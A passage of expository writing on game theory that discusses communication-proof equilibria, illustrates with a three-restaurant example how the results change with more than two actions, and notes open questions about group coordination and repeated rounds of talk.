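This more precise prediction requires players to know more about the population. In the main model, they can follow a communication-proof equilibrium without knowing how common each type is. When some types never give way, the rule for disagreements has to reflect how many players of those types favour each side, even if they are only a tiny part of the population.

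#### More actions, players and rounds

With more than two actions, only part of the main result carries over. One difficulty is that players may need to know more than each other's favourites. Suppose two people are choosing among three restaurants. Each values their own favourite at 10 and the other's favourite at 0, but both value the third restaurant at 8. A coin flip between the favourites gives them 5 each on average, so they would renegotiate if each knew how much the other valued the third. With two actions, no such compromise exists, and a player who names a favourite reveals her whole ranking.

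The results extend to larger groups in which everyone has to match. But Heller and Kuzmics leave open what happens when some members of a group can benefit by coordinating without the rest, as the two hunters did in Newton's group of three.

Extra rounds of talk make no difference in their game, but in some other games with private information, they can lead to outcomes that a single round cannot.
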